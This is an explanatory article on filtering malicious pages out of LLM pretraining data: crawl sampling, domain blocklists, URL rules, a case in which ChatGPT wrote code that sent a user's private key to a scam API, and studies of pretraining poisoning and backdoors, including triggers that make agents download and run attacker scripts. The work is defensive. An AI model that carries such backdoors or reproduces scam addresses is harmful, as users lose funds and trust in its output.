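# Keeping malicious websites out of web-scale training data

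## How web pages become training data, and how malicious ones get in

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large collection of text, called the corpus. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of modern corpora at up to 15 trillion tokens, drawn from web pages, code repositories and social media, which is more than any team of people could read before training.

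Some web pages collected for training belong to scammers, malware distributors, or people who want to alter what a model produces. Keeping these pages out involves both security and data cleaning, and most tools for either start from a page's address.

### Addresses and registered domains

In the web address, or URL, docs.example.com/guide/start, the host is docs.example.com, the name of the machine that answers the request, and /guide/start is the path to one page on it. A full URL also starts with a scheme, usually https, and may end with a query, which is a question mark followed by settings such as a language or a search term.

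Within the host, example.com is the registered domain, the part that someone buys. Its owner can put any number of names in front of it (docs, api, login) for free and without permission, so a list of hosts is much easier to evade than a list of registered domains. A registered domain can have more than two parts. In shop.example.co.uk it is example.co.uk, because the public registers names under co.uk. Software usually finds the boundary with the Public Suffix List, an openly maintained catalogue of endings such as com and co.uk.

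Buying a domain name is closer to renting it. A registrar, the company that sells the name, charges a yearly fee, often little more than ten dollars for a .com name, and enters the buyer in the central register for that ending for a term of one to ten years. The registrar does not review what the buyer intends to publish. If the owner stops paying, a .com name usually passes through a grace period of up to 45 days, then 30 days in which the old owner can still recover it for a higher fee, then five days of pending deletion, after which anyone may register it. Registrars auction many lapsed names before they reach that point, and specialist firms compete to register the rest within seconds of their release. Any old links to the name then lead to whatever the new owner publishes, which makes expired domains useful to an attacker.

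### What the crawler fetches

Suppose that a scammer has put a page of programming documentation on a domain bought last month. Before the page can enter a training corpus, a crawler must fetch it. A crawler is a program that requests pages automatically and stores the replies. Large AI developers run their own crawlers, but the best-documented source is Common Crawl, a small nonprofit founded in 2007 that gives its archive away. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used some filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT descended. These figures are now dated, and several leading developers had already stopped describing their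 training data when Baack made the count.

Common Crawl has published one crawl snapshot for each month of 2026 so far. The October snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 tebibytes of uncompressed content. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts on 33.1 million registered domains, an average of about 65 pages per registered domain. About 0.7 billion of the URLs, roughly a third, had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

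Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web, and its main crawl engineer told Baack that the share of existing URLs it contains is "very, very small". Candidates come from a database called CrawlDB, which held about 25 billion URLs in August 2023. Replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, the engineer Sebastian Nagel described the selection as a stratified sample in which each registered domain is a stratum and the domain's rank by harmonic centrality determines how many of its pages the crawler takes.

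Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain lies to all others in the network of links. Common Crawl defines the score of a domain *v* as

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over all other domains u,

where d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A domain that links straight to *v* adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds one half, and so on. Common Crawl prefers this to PageRank, the measure that Google made famous, because a ring of spam sites linking to one another can inflate PageRank more easily.

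A scammer could still raise a new site's score under this definition. Links from a thousand spam domains that nobody else links to would add 1,000. A single link from a platform that a million domains link to would add 1 for the platform and up to half a million for the domains that link to it, if the link graph includes that single link. These figures are calculated from the definition and aren't evidence that anyone has gamed the crawl this way. A scammer could more simply publish on the platform itself, which already gets a large sample because it ranks highly. Common Crawl tells website owners that a higher score brings more frequent crawling, and this applies to scammers' sites too.

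Common Crawl's staff do not vet pages for safety. Baack describes this as a deliberate choice. Researchers who study hate speech, for example, need it in the archive, so the staff leave classification to the people who use the data. The one exception is spam, which the staff watch for and intervene manually to limit, largely because a network of junk pages can trap the crawler.

Common Crawl (2026) explains in a post on measuring coverage that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so the latest snapshot does not show everything the archive holds for a site. Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, modelled the crawls of 2020 to 2025 statistically and found that a single uniform population of domains could not account for the overlaps between them. A persistent core plus a changing shell fitted much better, although the shell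 was not uniform either. A scam domain that lives for a few weeks would presumably belong to the shell. It may appear in only one snapshot, but its page stays in the archive long after the site goes offline and can still end up in training data, because corpus builders commonly combine snapshots from several years.

### From snapshot to corpus

Common Crawl stores each captured page in WARC format, with its HTML code and some metadata. It cuts off very long files, and the limit has been 5 mebibytes since March 2025. A second set, the WET files, contains only the plain text. In the August 2026 release, the compressed WET files take up about 7 per cent as much space as the WARC files.

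Text extraction removes tags, scripts and styling, and better extractors also remove menus and advertisements. In HTML, a link's target sits inside a tag, behind visible words such as "click here". Many extractors keep the words and discard the target, which removes malicious addresses by accident. But addresses written out in the visible text survive, including those in code samples, which make up most of the scammer's documentation page.

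The next step is the URL filter, which compares the page's address with a blocklist of domains or URLs to exclude. Many builders run it before text extraction because it needs only the address and spares them from processing pages they will discard. The page passes if nobody has yet added the scammer's month-old domain to the list. Builders can do much of this work without opening the archive itself, because Common Crawl publishes an index with one row per captured page. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets and carries a copy of the crawl, each row gives the host, the language, the file type, the result of the request and a pointer to the stored content. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides domain counts for 96 unfiltered snapshots and the URLs that remained in three filtered corpora, so that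 an auditor can compare the data before and after filtering.

A language filter then estimates each page's language and drops pages that aren't in the chosen languages. Next, a quality filter keeps pages that resemble well-formed text. It uses either rules, such as a minimum length and limits on symbols and repeated lines, or a classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad pages. Neither version checks whether a page is true or safe. Competent documentation in fluent English tends to pass, and scammers have every reason to write competently. Rules against symbols might remove a page full of code, but they would also remove honest documentation. Baack judged the filtering behind the most popular versions of Common Crawl simplistic, with much of it aimed at pornography and boilerplate. Most builders in that review had reused somebody else's filtered version, so pages that one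 filter missed ended up in the training data of many models.

The last large step removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. A common method for finding near-copies is MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of words and condenses the set of runs into a short signature. The chance that two documents' signatures agree at any one position equals the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together, |A∩B| / |A∪B|, where A and B are the two sets of runs. If the signatures agree often enough, the builder keeps one document and drops the other. Deduplication keeps one copy whatever the text contains, so a scammer who pastes the same text on fifty sites may still end up with a single copy in the corpus, and fifty rewritten versions can all survive.

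The remaining pages go into the corpus, usually alongside other collections. Code often comes separately, from copies of public repositories, in which case filtering the web pages has no effect on it. If builders discard the source URLs at this point, they can no longer find a page in the corpus when someone reports its domain.

### Three kinds of malicious page

Security companies usually call a page malicious if it harms the person who opens it. Phishing pages imitate banks or wallet services to collect passwords, scam shops take money for goods they never send, and other pages install malware. In training data, the risk is instead that a model learns the pages' wording or repeats their addresses.

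Other pages are harmless to visitors, who see only odd or dull text, but are meant to change models trained on them. Placing content in training data for this purpose is called data poisoning. Such a page might repeat a false claim about a company in many wordings, or pair an unusual phrase with the response the attacker wants a model to give when that phrase appears in its input.

Other pages look harmless but contain a malicious link. The page may be a tutorial, a forum answer or a software project's description, often on a reputable site, and its own address is clean. The author may have intended the link for human readers, models, or both.

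The usual security tools deal well only with pages that harm a visitor, because they were designed to protect visitors. Chen and colleagues used two large lists of scam addresses, one from MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, and one from the security firm PhishFort. Both companies build their lists into browser plugins that warn people about an address when they visit it. Dead sites no longer matter for that purpose, but they matter for a training corpus because their text may persist in old snapshots. Chen and colleagues could still retrieve static content from only 28,570 of the roughly 307,000 entries in the two lists.

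A scanner that opens a page and watches for a download or a fake login form will likewise find nothing wrong with a poisoned encyclopedia article. It will also pass the tutorial, unless someone has set it up to extract every address from the text and look each one up. Even then, the address may be an API endpoint, which receives data from programs and has no page for a human visitor to see.

### The solanaapis case

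One such endpoint cost a ChatGPT user about $2,500 in November 2024. The user, who posts as r_cky0, wanted a program to buy a particular small cryptocurrency. Chen and colleagues reconstruct the exchange from the chat log he published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain, Ethereum. When the user corrected it to Solana, it wrote a general script built on a legitimate library. He then added that the program had to buy from pump.fun, a popular trading site on Solana, and the next version sent requests containing his wallet's private key to an address on api.solanaapis.com.

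Whoever holds a private key controls everything in the wallet. A legitimate trading service never asks for it, because the user's own computer can sign each transaction and send only the signature. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the code openly sent the key, which appeared directly below a comment labelling the data to be sent. The code also contained syntax errors, and the user needed several rounds of debugging with ChatGPT before it ran. He had used his main wallet, and someone emptied it within 30 minutes of the request. Azuma (2024), in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, reports that the user traced the money to a wallet, apparently the thief's main one, that had taken in more than $100,000.

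The scammers advertised token purchases on Pump.fun through "SolanaAPIs" in nearly the words the user had typed. Pump.fun offered no official trading API, so no genuine documentation competed for the query. The scammers had spread their documentation across the code-sharing site GitHub, the API catalogue Postman, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and the blogging site Medium. According to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the security firm Scam Sniffer found a GitHub account named "solanaapisdev" that had created several repositories in the preceding months. GitHub quickly removed a repository that the victim reported. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues found the operation still active and little changed, except that its main domain had moved to solanaapis.net, a different registered domain that a blocklist entry for solanaapis.com would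 not cover.

The explanations for how the address reached ChatGPT's answer are inferences. Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, called the incident AI poisoning. Azuma thought contaminated training data was the likely cause, and Chen and colleagues present the theft as a real case of that risk. But according to an editor's note in the CryptoSlate article, the user's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had run a live web search and copied the address from a result.

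The dates also favour the search explanation. Yu Xian said the domain was two months old at the time of the theft, which puts its registration around September 2024. GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model that autumn, had a training cutoff of October 2023, according to Digital Trends. Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025) quotes OpenAI release notes that give November 2023 and record a move to June 2024 in January 2025. All of these cutoffs fall before the domain was registered. This does not settle the point, because the victim may not have been using GPT-4o and OpenAI could have added later material in a subsequent round of training. Still, the evidence better supports a live search, in which case filtering the training corpus would not have prevented the theft.

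The scammers' intentions are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues believe the scammers scattered the documentation so that both programmers and AI systems would find it. Scam Sniffer went further and described the repositories as an attempt to manipulate models. But the same pages would also have worked to catch programmers searching by hand.

The material can still contaminate a corpus. From autumn 2024 it was on platforms that crawlers sample heavily, so models trained since then may have learned it. Chen and colleagues' audit, which tested models without a search tool, provides better evidence that models pick up scam addresses in training. A builder checking a corpus for this scam can look up solanaapis.com in the index of each snapshot, but that finds only pages on the domain itself. The copies on GitHub and Medium are on legitimate domains, so finding them requires searching the text.

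## Deciding what to exclude and how thorough to be

GitHub is a legitimate site, and most of what people publish there is useful, so a builder who wants to keep the solanaapis documentation out of a corpus has to decide whether to drop one file, everything from one account, or all of GitHub. Builders should settle such questions before any filter runs, because the answers determine which lists they need, what they must record about each page, and how anyone can later check whether the filtering worked.

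### Which pages to exclude

Some malicious pages matter more than others in training data. A phishing page is often little more than a copied login form, so a model learns almost nothing from it. Scam documentation with a working address in its code samples is worse. Pages written to poison a model matter most and are the hardest to identify.

Some sites are malicious only for a time. If someone hacks a school's website and fills it with scam pages for three weeks, the school's own pages are still worth keeping. A crawl snapshot stores the time of each fetch, so a builder can exclude only the captures from those weeks, provided that the blocklist gives dates. The same problem arises when a scammer buys an expired domain, because an undated blocklist entry also removes whatever the previous, honest owner published there.

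### Page, domain or passage

A sensible rule is to exclude everything the malicious page's author controls, and nothing else. If a scammer registered the domain, that means excluding the whole domain, including pages that look harmless and any hosts the scammer adds later. Wrongly excluding a domain usually loses little data, because the average registered domain contributes only a few dozen pages to a crawl.

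Excluding a whole domain removes much more legitimate content when many unrelated people publish under it. On GitHub or Medium, the rule calls for excluding only the account, which usually means matching the start of the path as well as the host. Some hosting services instead give each customer a separate subdomain, such as username.github.io. The Public Suffix List has a section for these services, and software that uses it treats each customer's subdomain as a registered domain. Software that skips the section will exclude every site on github.io if one of them is malicious.

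Someone who posts a malicious answer in a forum thread controls only that answer. The builder can remove it and keep the rest of the thread, but has to do this on the HTML, because text extraction often erases the boundaries between posts. Deleting only the address is easier, since a program can recognise addresses by their form, but the surrounding advice may still tell readers to send their private key to a trading service. This method also misses poisoned passages that contain no address.

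### Deleting or labelling

A builder can delete a flagged page, or store it with a label recording which list flagged it and when, and have the training run skip pages with certain labels. Both methods keep the page out of training, but labelling is reversible, which matters because threat databases sometimes list harmless sites. Labelled pages are also useful for testing the next version of a filter. But someone may train on them by mistake, and a builder who publishes the whole store also republishes live scam addresses. The builder can avoid most of these problems by keeping the labelled store private and releasing a copy without the flagged pages.

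Some measures stop short of excluding pages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss downweighting anonymous web text, which means sampling it less often than text from trusted sources. Halving the sampling rate would cut 500 poisoned pages to about 250, which may or may not be enough. A model could also rewrite pages before training, but in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that about two thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting, although gibberish did not.

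### Security research that quotes malicious addresses

A report on the Solana theft has to name solanaapis.com, so a filter that drops every page containing a listed address would remove the warnings along with the scam. If some of the scammers' copies got past the filter under a new address, the model would learn about the service only from the scammers.

Security research is worth keeping mainly because its warnings connect malicious addresses with theft, and because people who use models for defensive work need those models to know how scams operate. But a model may learn an address without the warning, and a scammer who knows that a dataset builder exempts security reports from filtering can write pages that resemble them.

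The exemption is therefore safer for a short list of known publishers than for any page that reads like a warning. Security researchers often "defang" an address by writing hxxp for http or putting brackets around the dots, so that nobody opens it by accident. Many of their reports will therefore pass a filter that looks for exact matches, even without the exemption. The builder can defang any live addresses left on the exempt pages, which keeps the name readable and means that code copying the altered address will not run.

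### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

No filter catches everything, so a builder needs to know roughly how much malicious content is acceptable in a corpus. Researchers long expressed this limit as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the tokens with invented chats between a user and an assistant, then gave the models clean post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

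Three of their four attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a chosen product or a false fact for every user. All except the harmful-requests attack still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of tokens were poisoned.

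If the success of an attack depends on the percentage of poisoned text rather than the amount, a large corpus offers some protection, because 0.001 per cent of 15 trillion tokens is 150 million tokens. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so the percentage and the amount of poison changed together, and their results cannot show which mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned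 documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so random text scores high.

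The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as their share of the text fell by a factor of more than 20.

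Two smaller sets of experiments showed the same pattern. One continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. The other fine-tuned a finished assistant to comply with harmful requests, and the number of poisoned examples still determined the outcome when clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The attacker probably also benefits because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so more clean text doesn't contradict the planted rule.

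### What the 2026 experiments add

Later work supports the importance of the count but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs aimed at planting a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Yet no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when 750 made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

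Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that carry out tasks with computer commands. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an innocent request. With 0.1 per cent of the corpus poisoned, the largest agent still issued the malicious command after all post-training. It did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests containing the trigger, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest agent.

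These results came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Sample conversations showing the same behaviour reached only 3.2 per cent in the largest model. This complicates the case for keeping security research, because describing a harmful behaviour isn't necessarily safer than demonstrating it. But the poisoned documents presented the command as routine, and Hu and colleagues did not test documents that warned against it.

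With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five of their runs. This doesn't cleanly refute the earlier result, because their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, so the 250 documents held about an eighth as much poisoned text. The behaviour was also harder to plant. A limit on the number of documents alone is easy to get around. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the 2025 study, notes that an attacker with one guaranteed page could make the page longer.

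The smaller runs also don't show whether the number of documents needed for this kind of attack stays constant across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rate after post-training was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the results are probably too noisy to support a trend.

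The largest corpus in the work of Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, while recent commercial training corpora of 15 trillion tokens are nearly 60 times as large. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Two other results give builders no reason to expect larger models to be safer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one in adapter fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to a finished model. Hu and colleagues also found larger models more vulnerable when the poisoned share was fixed at 0.1 per cent.

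Souly et al. did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. show that some backdoors do survive post-training, while *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the wider evidence on fine-tuning as a defence is mixed.

Even less is known about harms without a trigger, such as a bias towards one company's products. Zhang and colleagues produced this effect by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens, but did not test how little would be enough. Graf and colleagues found that most of a similar effect faded after instruction tuning. Because the corpus also contains honest text on the same subject, dilution may well protect the model from these harms, though it doesn't protect against a rare trigger.

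### What 99.9 per cent recall leaves behind

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 malicious pages and a filter catches 99.9 per cent of them, leaving 1,000. If one actor wrote 250 of those to plant the same backdoor, the corpus still contains as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The 1,000 pages would not add up to a backdoor if unrelated scammers had written one each, because no trigger would recur.

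What unrelated junk can do is lower the model's general quality, and that does depend on its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on randomly corrupted data and found that the damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The values of C and a varied with model size and training time. A thousand pages among the 2.14 billion of the August crawl are about one in two million. Halder and colleagues worked with much larger shares, so applying their formula here is an extrapolation, but the loss should be too small to notice.

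A filter that misses one of an actor's pages is likely to miss the others, because they often share a domain, a template or a style. In the example, a filter could miss all 250 pages of a single campaign, catch every other malicious page, and still have a recall of 99.975 per cent. If the filter missed pages independently of one another, an actor with *n* pages would keep *n*(1 − r) of them on average, where r is the recall. At 99.9 per cent recall, the actor would then have to publish 250,000 pages to keep 250.

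Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. The example suggests that even near-perfect recall is not enough if it is averaged over all malicious pages. A builder also needs to know how many pages from any one campaign survived, which requires grouping known malicious pages by domain, wording and the addresses they quote. The builder should deduplicate the pages before counting them.

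Raising recall usually means wrongly removing more harmless pages. If a filter flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless pages in a crawl of 2.14 billion, it removes about 2.1 million of them, roughly two for every malicious page it catches in this example. A corpus can lose that many pages without much harm if they are scattered at random, but not if they are mostly security reports or mostly come from one community. Zhang and colleagues warn that rule-based filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

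### Memorised scam links

A model can also learn a scam address from its training text without a planted backdoor, and reproduce it when a user asks a related question. The figure of 250 is of little use for estimating this risk, because it comes from an experiment in which the model learned one response, from many documents, to a phrase that appeared nowhere else. A scam address competes with any answers to the same question on honest pages.

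Thousands of good pages may outweigh hundreds of bad ones on a common question, but an obscure question may have no good pages. Pump.fun never offered a trading API, for example, so a handful of scam pages about one might be enough to shape a model's answer. Page counts are also a poor measure because one tutorial can repeat an address in twenty code samples, and many differently worded pages can promote the same address.

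The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained agents that learned to produce an attacker's address in response to ordinary file paths. But the agents learned this from a deliberate rule, repeated in roughly half a million documents at the 0.1 per cent rate, so the result shows little about addresses that a model picks up by chance. A builder should count how often each known scam address still appears in the corpus, starting with those in code, where users are most likely to run them without reading them.

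## Removing pages with a domain blocklist

A domain blocklist is the easiest way to exclude pages that a malicious author controls. Most open pipelines use one, but mainly to remove pornography, and the usual list contains few scam or malware sites.

### From a URL to a decision

The first step is to normalise the URL, which means converting the different ways of writing one address to a single form. For example, HTTPS://WWW.Example.co.uk:443/Guide#top becomes https://www.example.co.uk/Guide. Capital letters make no difference in the scheme or the host, 443 is the default port for https, and a browser never sends the part after the # sign to the server. The path keeps its capital letter because many servers treat /Guide and /guide as different pages.

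Some addresses are harder to read correctly. In https://mybank.example@scam.example/login, the host is scam.example, and everything between https:// and the @ sign is a username. A home-made search pattern that takes the first domain-like string will look up mybank.example instead. The domain name system stores bücher.example as xn--bcher-kva.example, so a page recorded under one spelling won't match a list entry in the other. A standard URL parser handles most of these cases, but the builder has to run the list entries through it as well. A stray space at the end of an entry can stop it from matching without producing an error message.

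Next, the software finds the registered domain. It compares the end of the host with the Public Suffix List, takes the longest ending that matches, and adds one more label (the text between two dots). For www.example.co.uk, the longest listed ending is co.uk, so the registered domain is example.co.uk. Keeping only the last two labels would give co.uk, and a single blocklist entry shortened that way would remove every site under co.uk. A host that is an IP address has no registered domain, so the software looks up the whole address.

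Lookups are fast because a program can hold the entries in a hash table, where a search takes about the same time for five million entries as for five thousand. The program looks up the full host, then removes one label at a time from the left and searches again until it reaches the registered domain. For api.eu.solanaapis.com that takes three lookups, and the last matches an entry for solanaapis.com. The program must compare whole labels, because checking only whether a host ends in "example.com" would also block notexample.com.

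After a match, the program checks a list of exceptions. Every large blocklist contains errors, and exceptions let the builder overrule them without editing the original list. Each exception should cover one entry in one category. If the pornography list wrongly includes a film magazine, the builder can ignore that entry and still act on a later report that someone has hacked the magazine's site to host phishing pages. If two rules conflict, the program should apply the narrower one, so that a blocked account stays blocked even when its platform is exempt.

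The last step is to log each removal with the URL, the fetch time, the entry that matched, its category and the date of the list. The builder can then restore pages after a correction and count removals by category. A total alone can mislead, because builders also use URL filters for purposes other than blocking malicious sites. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) also filtered out Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and Stack Exchange, because they expected other teams to combine RefinedWeb with separate collections from those sites and wanted to avoid duplicates.

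### How much of the address to match

A list entry can name a whole registered domain, one host, part of a path or a single page.

| Entry | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| example.com | Every page on every host under the domain | Removes innocent users if many people publish there |
| docs.example.com | One host and anything below it | The owner can create another host for free |
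| example.com/user1/ | One user's pages | The list must contain paths, and sites sometimes change them |
| example.com/user1/page?id=7 | One page | An extra setting in the query makes a different URL |

If a scammer registered the domain, the best entry is one that blocks the whole domain. Exact URLs work poorly because the owner can create unlimited new ones, and the crawler may have recorded the same page with a different query string. A builder can remove known tracking parameters before matching, but not every parameter, because on some sites the query string determines which page appears.

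Blogging platforms and shared hosts are harder to filter because a blocklist entry there should cover only one account. If accounts differ only in their paths, the program has to look up the host together with successively longer parts of the path, dividing the path only at slashes so that an entry for /user1 doesn't also remove /user10.

Some pipelines, such as the one described in *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), look up only the registered domain. The program shortens each host to the platform's own domain before the lookup, so an entry for one bad blog on the platform never matches. The exception is a platform in the Public Suffix List's section for hosting services, if the software uses that section. Shortening the list entries to fix the problem would block the entire platform.

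### The UT1 list

Many open pipelines take their domains from the UT1 list, which Université Toulouse Capitole in France built to filter its own network and publishes for free. *Le filtrage de la navigation Internet* (2005), a talk hosted by the French information-security association OSSIR, explains that unwanted sites were using 30 per cent of the university's bandwidth. The university also had legal duties, minors on its network, and concerns about productivity and security. Its internal lists held 604,000 entries at the time and grew by 50 to 200 a day. In one week the filter blocked 8,876 requests for adult pages and two for phishing pages. These figures are old and describe the browsing of about 20,000 people, but they give a fair idea of the list's original purpose.

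Fabrice Prigent maintains the list. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes a version of the open OSCAR corpus, reports that he updates the list two or three times a week. Entries come from people and from programs that search known indexes and follow up addresses already on the list. According to the 2005 talk, the main limitation of any such list is that it blocks only what it already contains.

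The list has separate files for domains and URLs. The URL file covers adult pages on sites that also host other material. According to Prigent's release notes, the adult category had 1,996,149 domains and 68,212 URLs in January 2020. A builder who loads only the domain file misses about one in thirty adult entries, the ones for these mixed sites.

Encryption has led network filters away from URLs, but a corpus builder has the full URL of every captured page and can still filter by it. *RPZ* (Prigent, 2014) describes how encryption was making it harder for a university to see which page a user requested. The university began to filter through the domain name system instead, giving false answers for blocked names. In Prigent's example, each blocked domain has one line for the name itself and a second, with an asterisk, that covers every host beneath it. Prigent lists the loss of URL-level filtering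 among the drawbacks.

*UT1 Blacklists*, from the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, describes a mirror of the list as it stood on 29 October 2024. The list had 65 categories, of which adult was by far the largest, with 4,642,992 entries. Phishing had 135,598 and malware 135,544, but the mirror describes them as the same list, so adding them together would double the apparent coverage of malicious sites.

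Many of the other categories are harmless, such as newspapers, banks, shops, sports and cooking. Some exist to keep sites accessible, including lists of websites suitable for young children, sites for disinfecting a computer, and sex education pages that filters might mistake for pornography. Like a network administrator, a corpus builder has to choose which categories to block, because using the whole directory as a blocklist would remove much of the press as well as pornography.

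According to Prigent's older notes, the phishing entries come second-hand from SURBL, a service that lists domains found in unwanted email. Builders can query threat feeds of this kind directly to avoid the delay of an extra copy. Prigent also warns in the notes that the lists may contain mistakes and asks users to report them by email.

### What RefinedWeb removed

RefinedWeb is a useful test of UT1 because it reports which categories were used and checks the errors. The ten categories had about 4.6 million entries, of which 4,516,478 were adult sites and only 42,445, less than one per cent, were phishing or malware sites. The other eight categories covered dating, gambling, file hosting, attack services, hate sites, chat, mixed adult sites and licensed French gambling. By comparison, the two lists of scam addresses that Chen and colleagues used in their audit had about 307,000 entries.

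Penedo and colleagues then ran the list over 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73 per cent. Some entries matched a single page and one matched about 79,000. The team inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches and found fewer than 100 benign domains, including blogging platforms and news sites about popular culture. These domains accounted for a significant part of the matched pages, so the team removed them from the list.

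A blocklist with few wrong entries can still remove many good pages, because wrongly listing one platform can remove more text than thousands of correct entries do. The list has 100 errors in 4.6 million entries, or about 0.002 per cent, but Penedo and colleagues do not give the exact share of wrongly matched pages, so their test does not provide a figure for precision.

Their method is still worth copying. A builder can run the list over a sample, sort the entries by the number of pages they match, and inspect those with the most matches. In the RefinedWeb test, at most about 1,500 entries can have matched more than 4,000 pages each, few enough for a small team to check by hand. This method finds the errors that would remove the most pages but misses smaller ones. A wrongly listed local newspaper or minority-language forum might have only a few hundred pages in the sample, so no one would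 inspect it. To estimate how often that happens, a builder could also check a random selection of entries with few matches.

The published counts don't show how many of the 6.04 million matches were phishing or malware. If every entry had matched the same number of pages, the malicious categories would have accounted for about 56,000, or roughly one page in 15,000. The true number may well be lower, because phishing sites tend to be small and disappear quickly. The result also gives little information about recall. Estimating recall would require taking malicious domains from an independent source, finding the ones in the crawl, and counting how many of those are in UT1.

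"URL filtering" in the description of a corpus therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its builder removed malicious sites. The filter may have worked as the builder intended and still left nearly all of them in place.

### Scoring the words in a URL

Blocklists miss new sites, so RefinedWeb added a filter that looks for suspicious words in the URL. It uses three word lists and requires more evidence for more ambiguous words. The filter removes a page if a word on the strictest list, such as "xvideos", appears anywhere in its URL, even if dots or hyphens break the word up. Words such as "porn" or "orgy" count only as whole words. For milder words, such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort", the filter needs at least two matches.

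Penedo and colleagues drew up the lists by inspecting pages and comparing the results with those of a toxic-language detector. They left out fragments such as "ass", which would have removed pages about Massachusetts. The requirement for two mild words protects many medical and legal pages, where one of those words may appear for good reason. They also avoided banning words in the text itself, the method used for the earlier C4 corpus, because it removes too much medical and legal writing.

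Small changes in the matching rule can change which pages are removed. Suppose a used-car advertisement has "ford-escort-essex" in its URL. RefinedWeb's rule finds only one mild word, "escort", and keeps the page. The corresponding rule in FLUX also matches fragments of words, so if its list contains the same terms, it will find "sex" inside "essex" as well and remove the page. FLUX also reverses RefinedWeb's conditions for the other two lists, so its "strict" words need separators around them and its "hard" words match anywhere. If someone copied RefinedWeb's lists into FLUX under their old names, "orgy" would match inside "porgy" in a URL and remove pages about *Porgy and Bess*.

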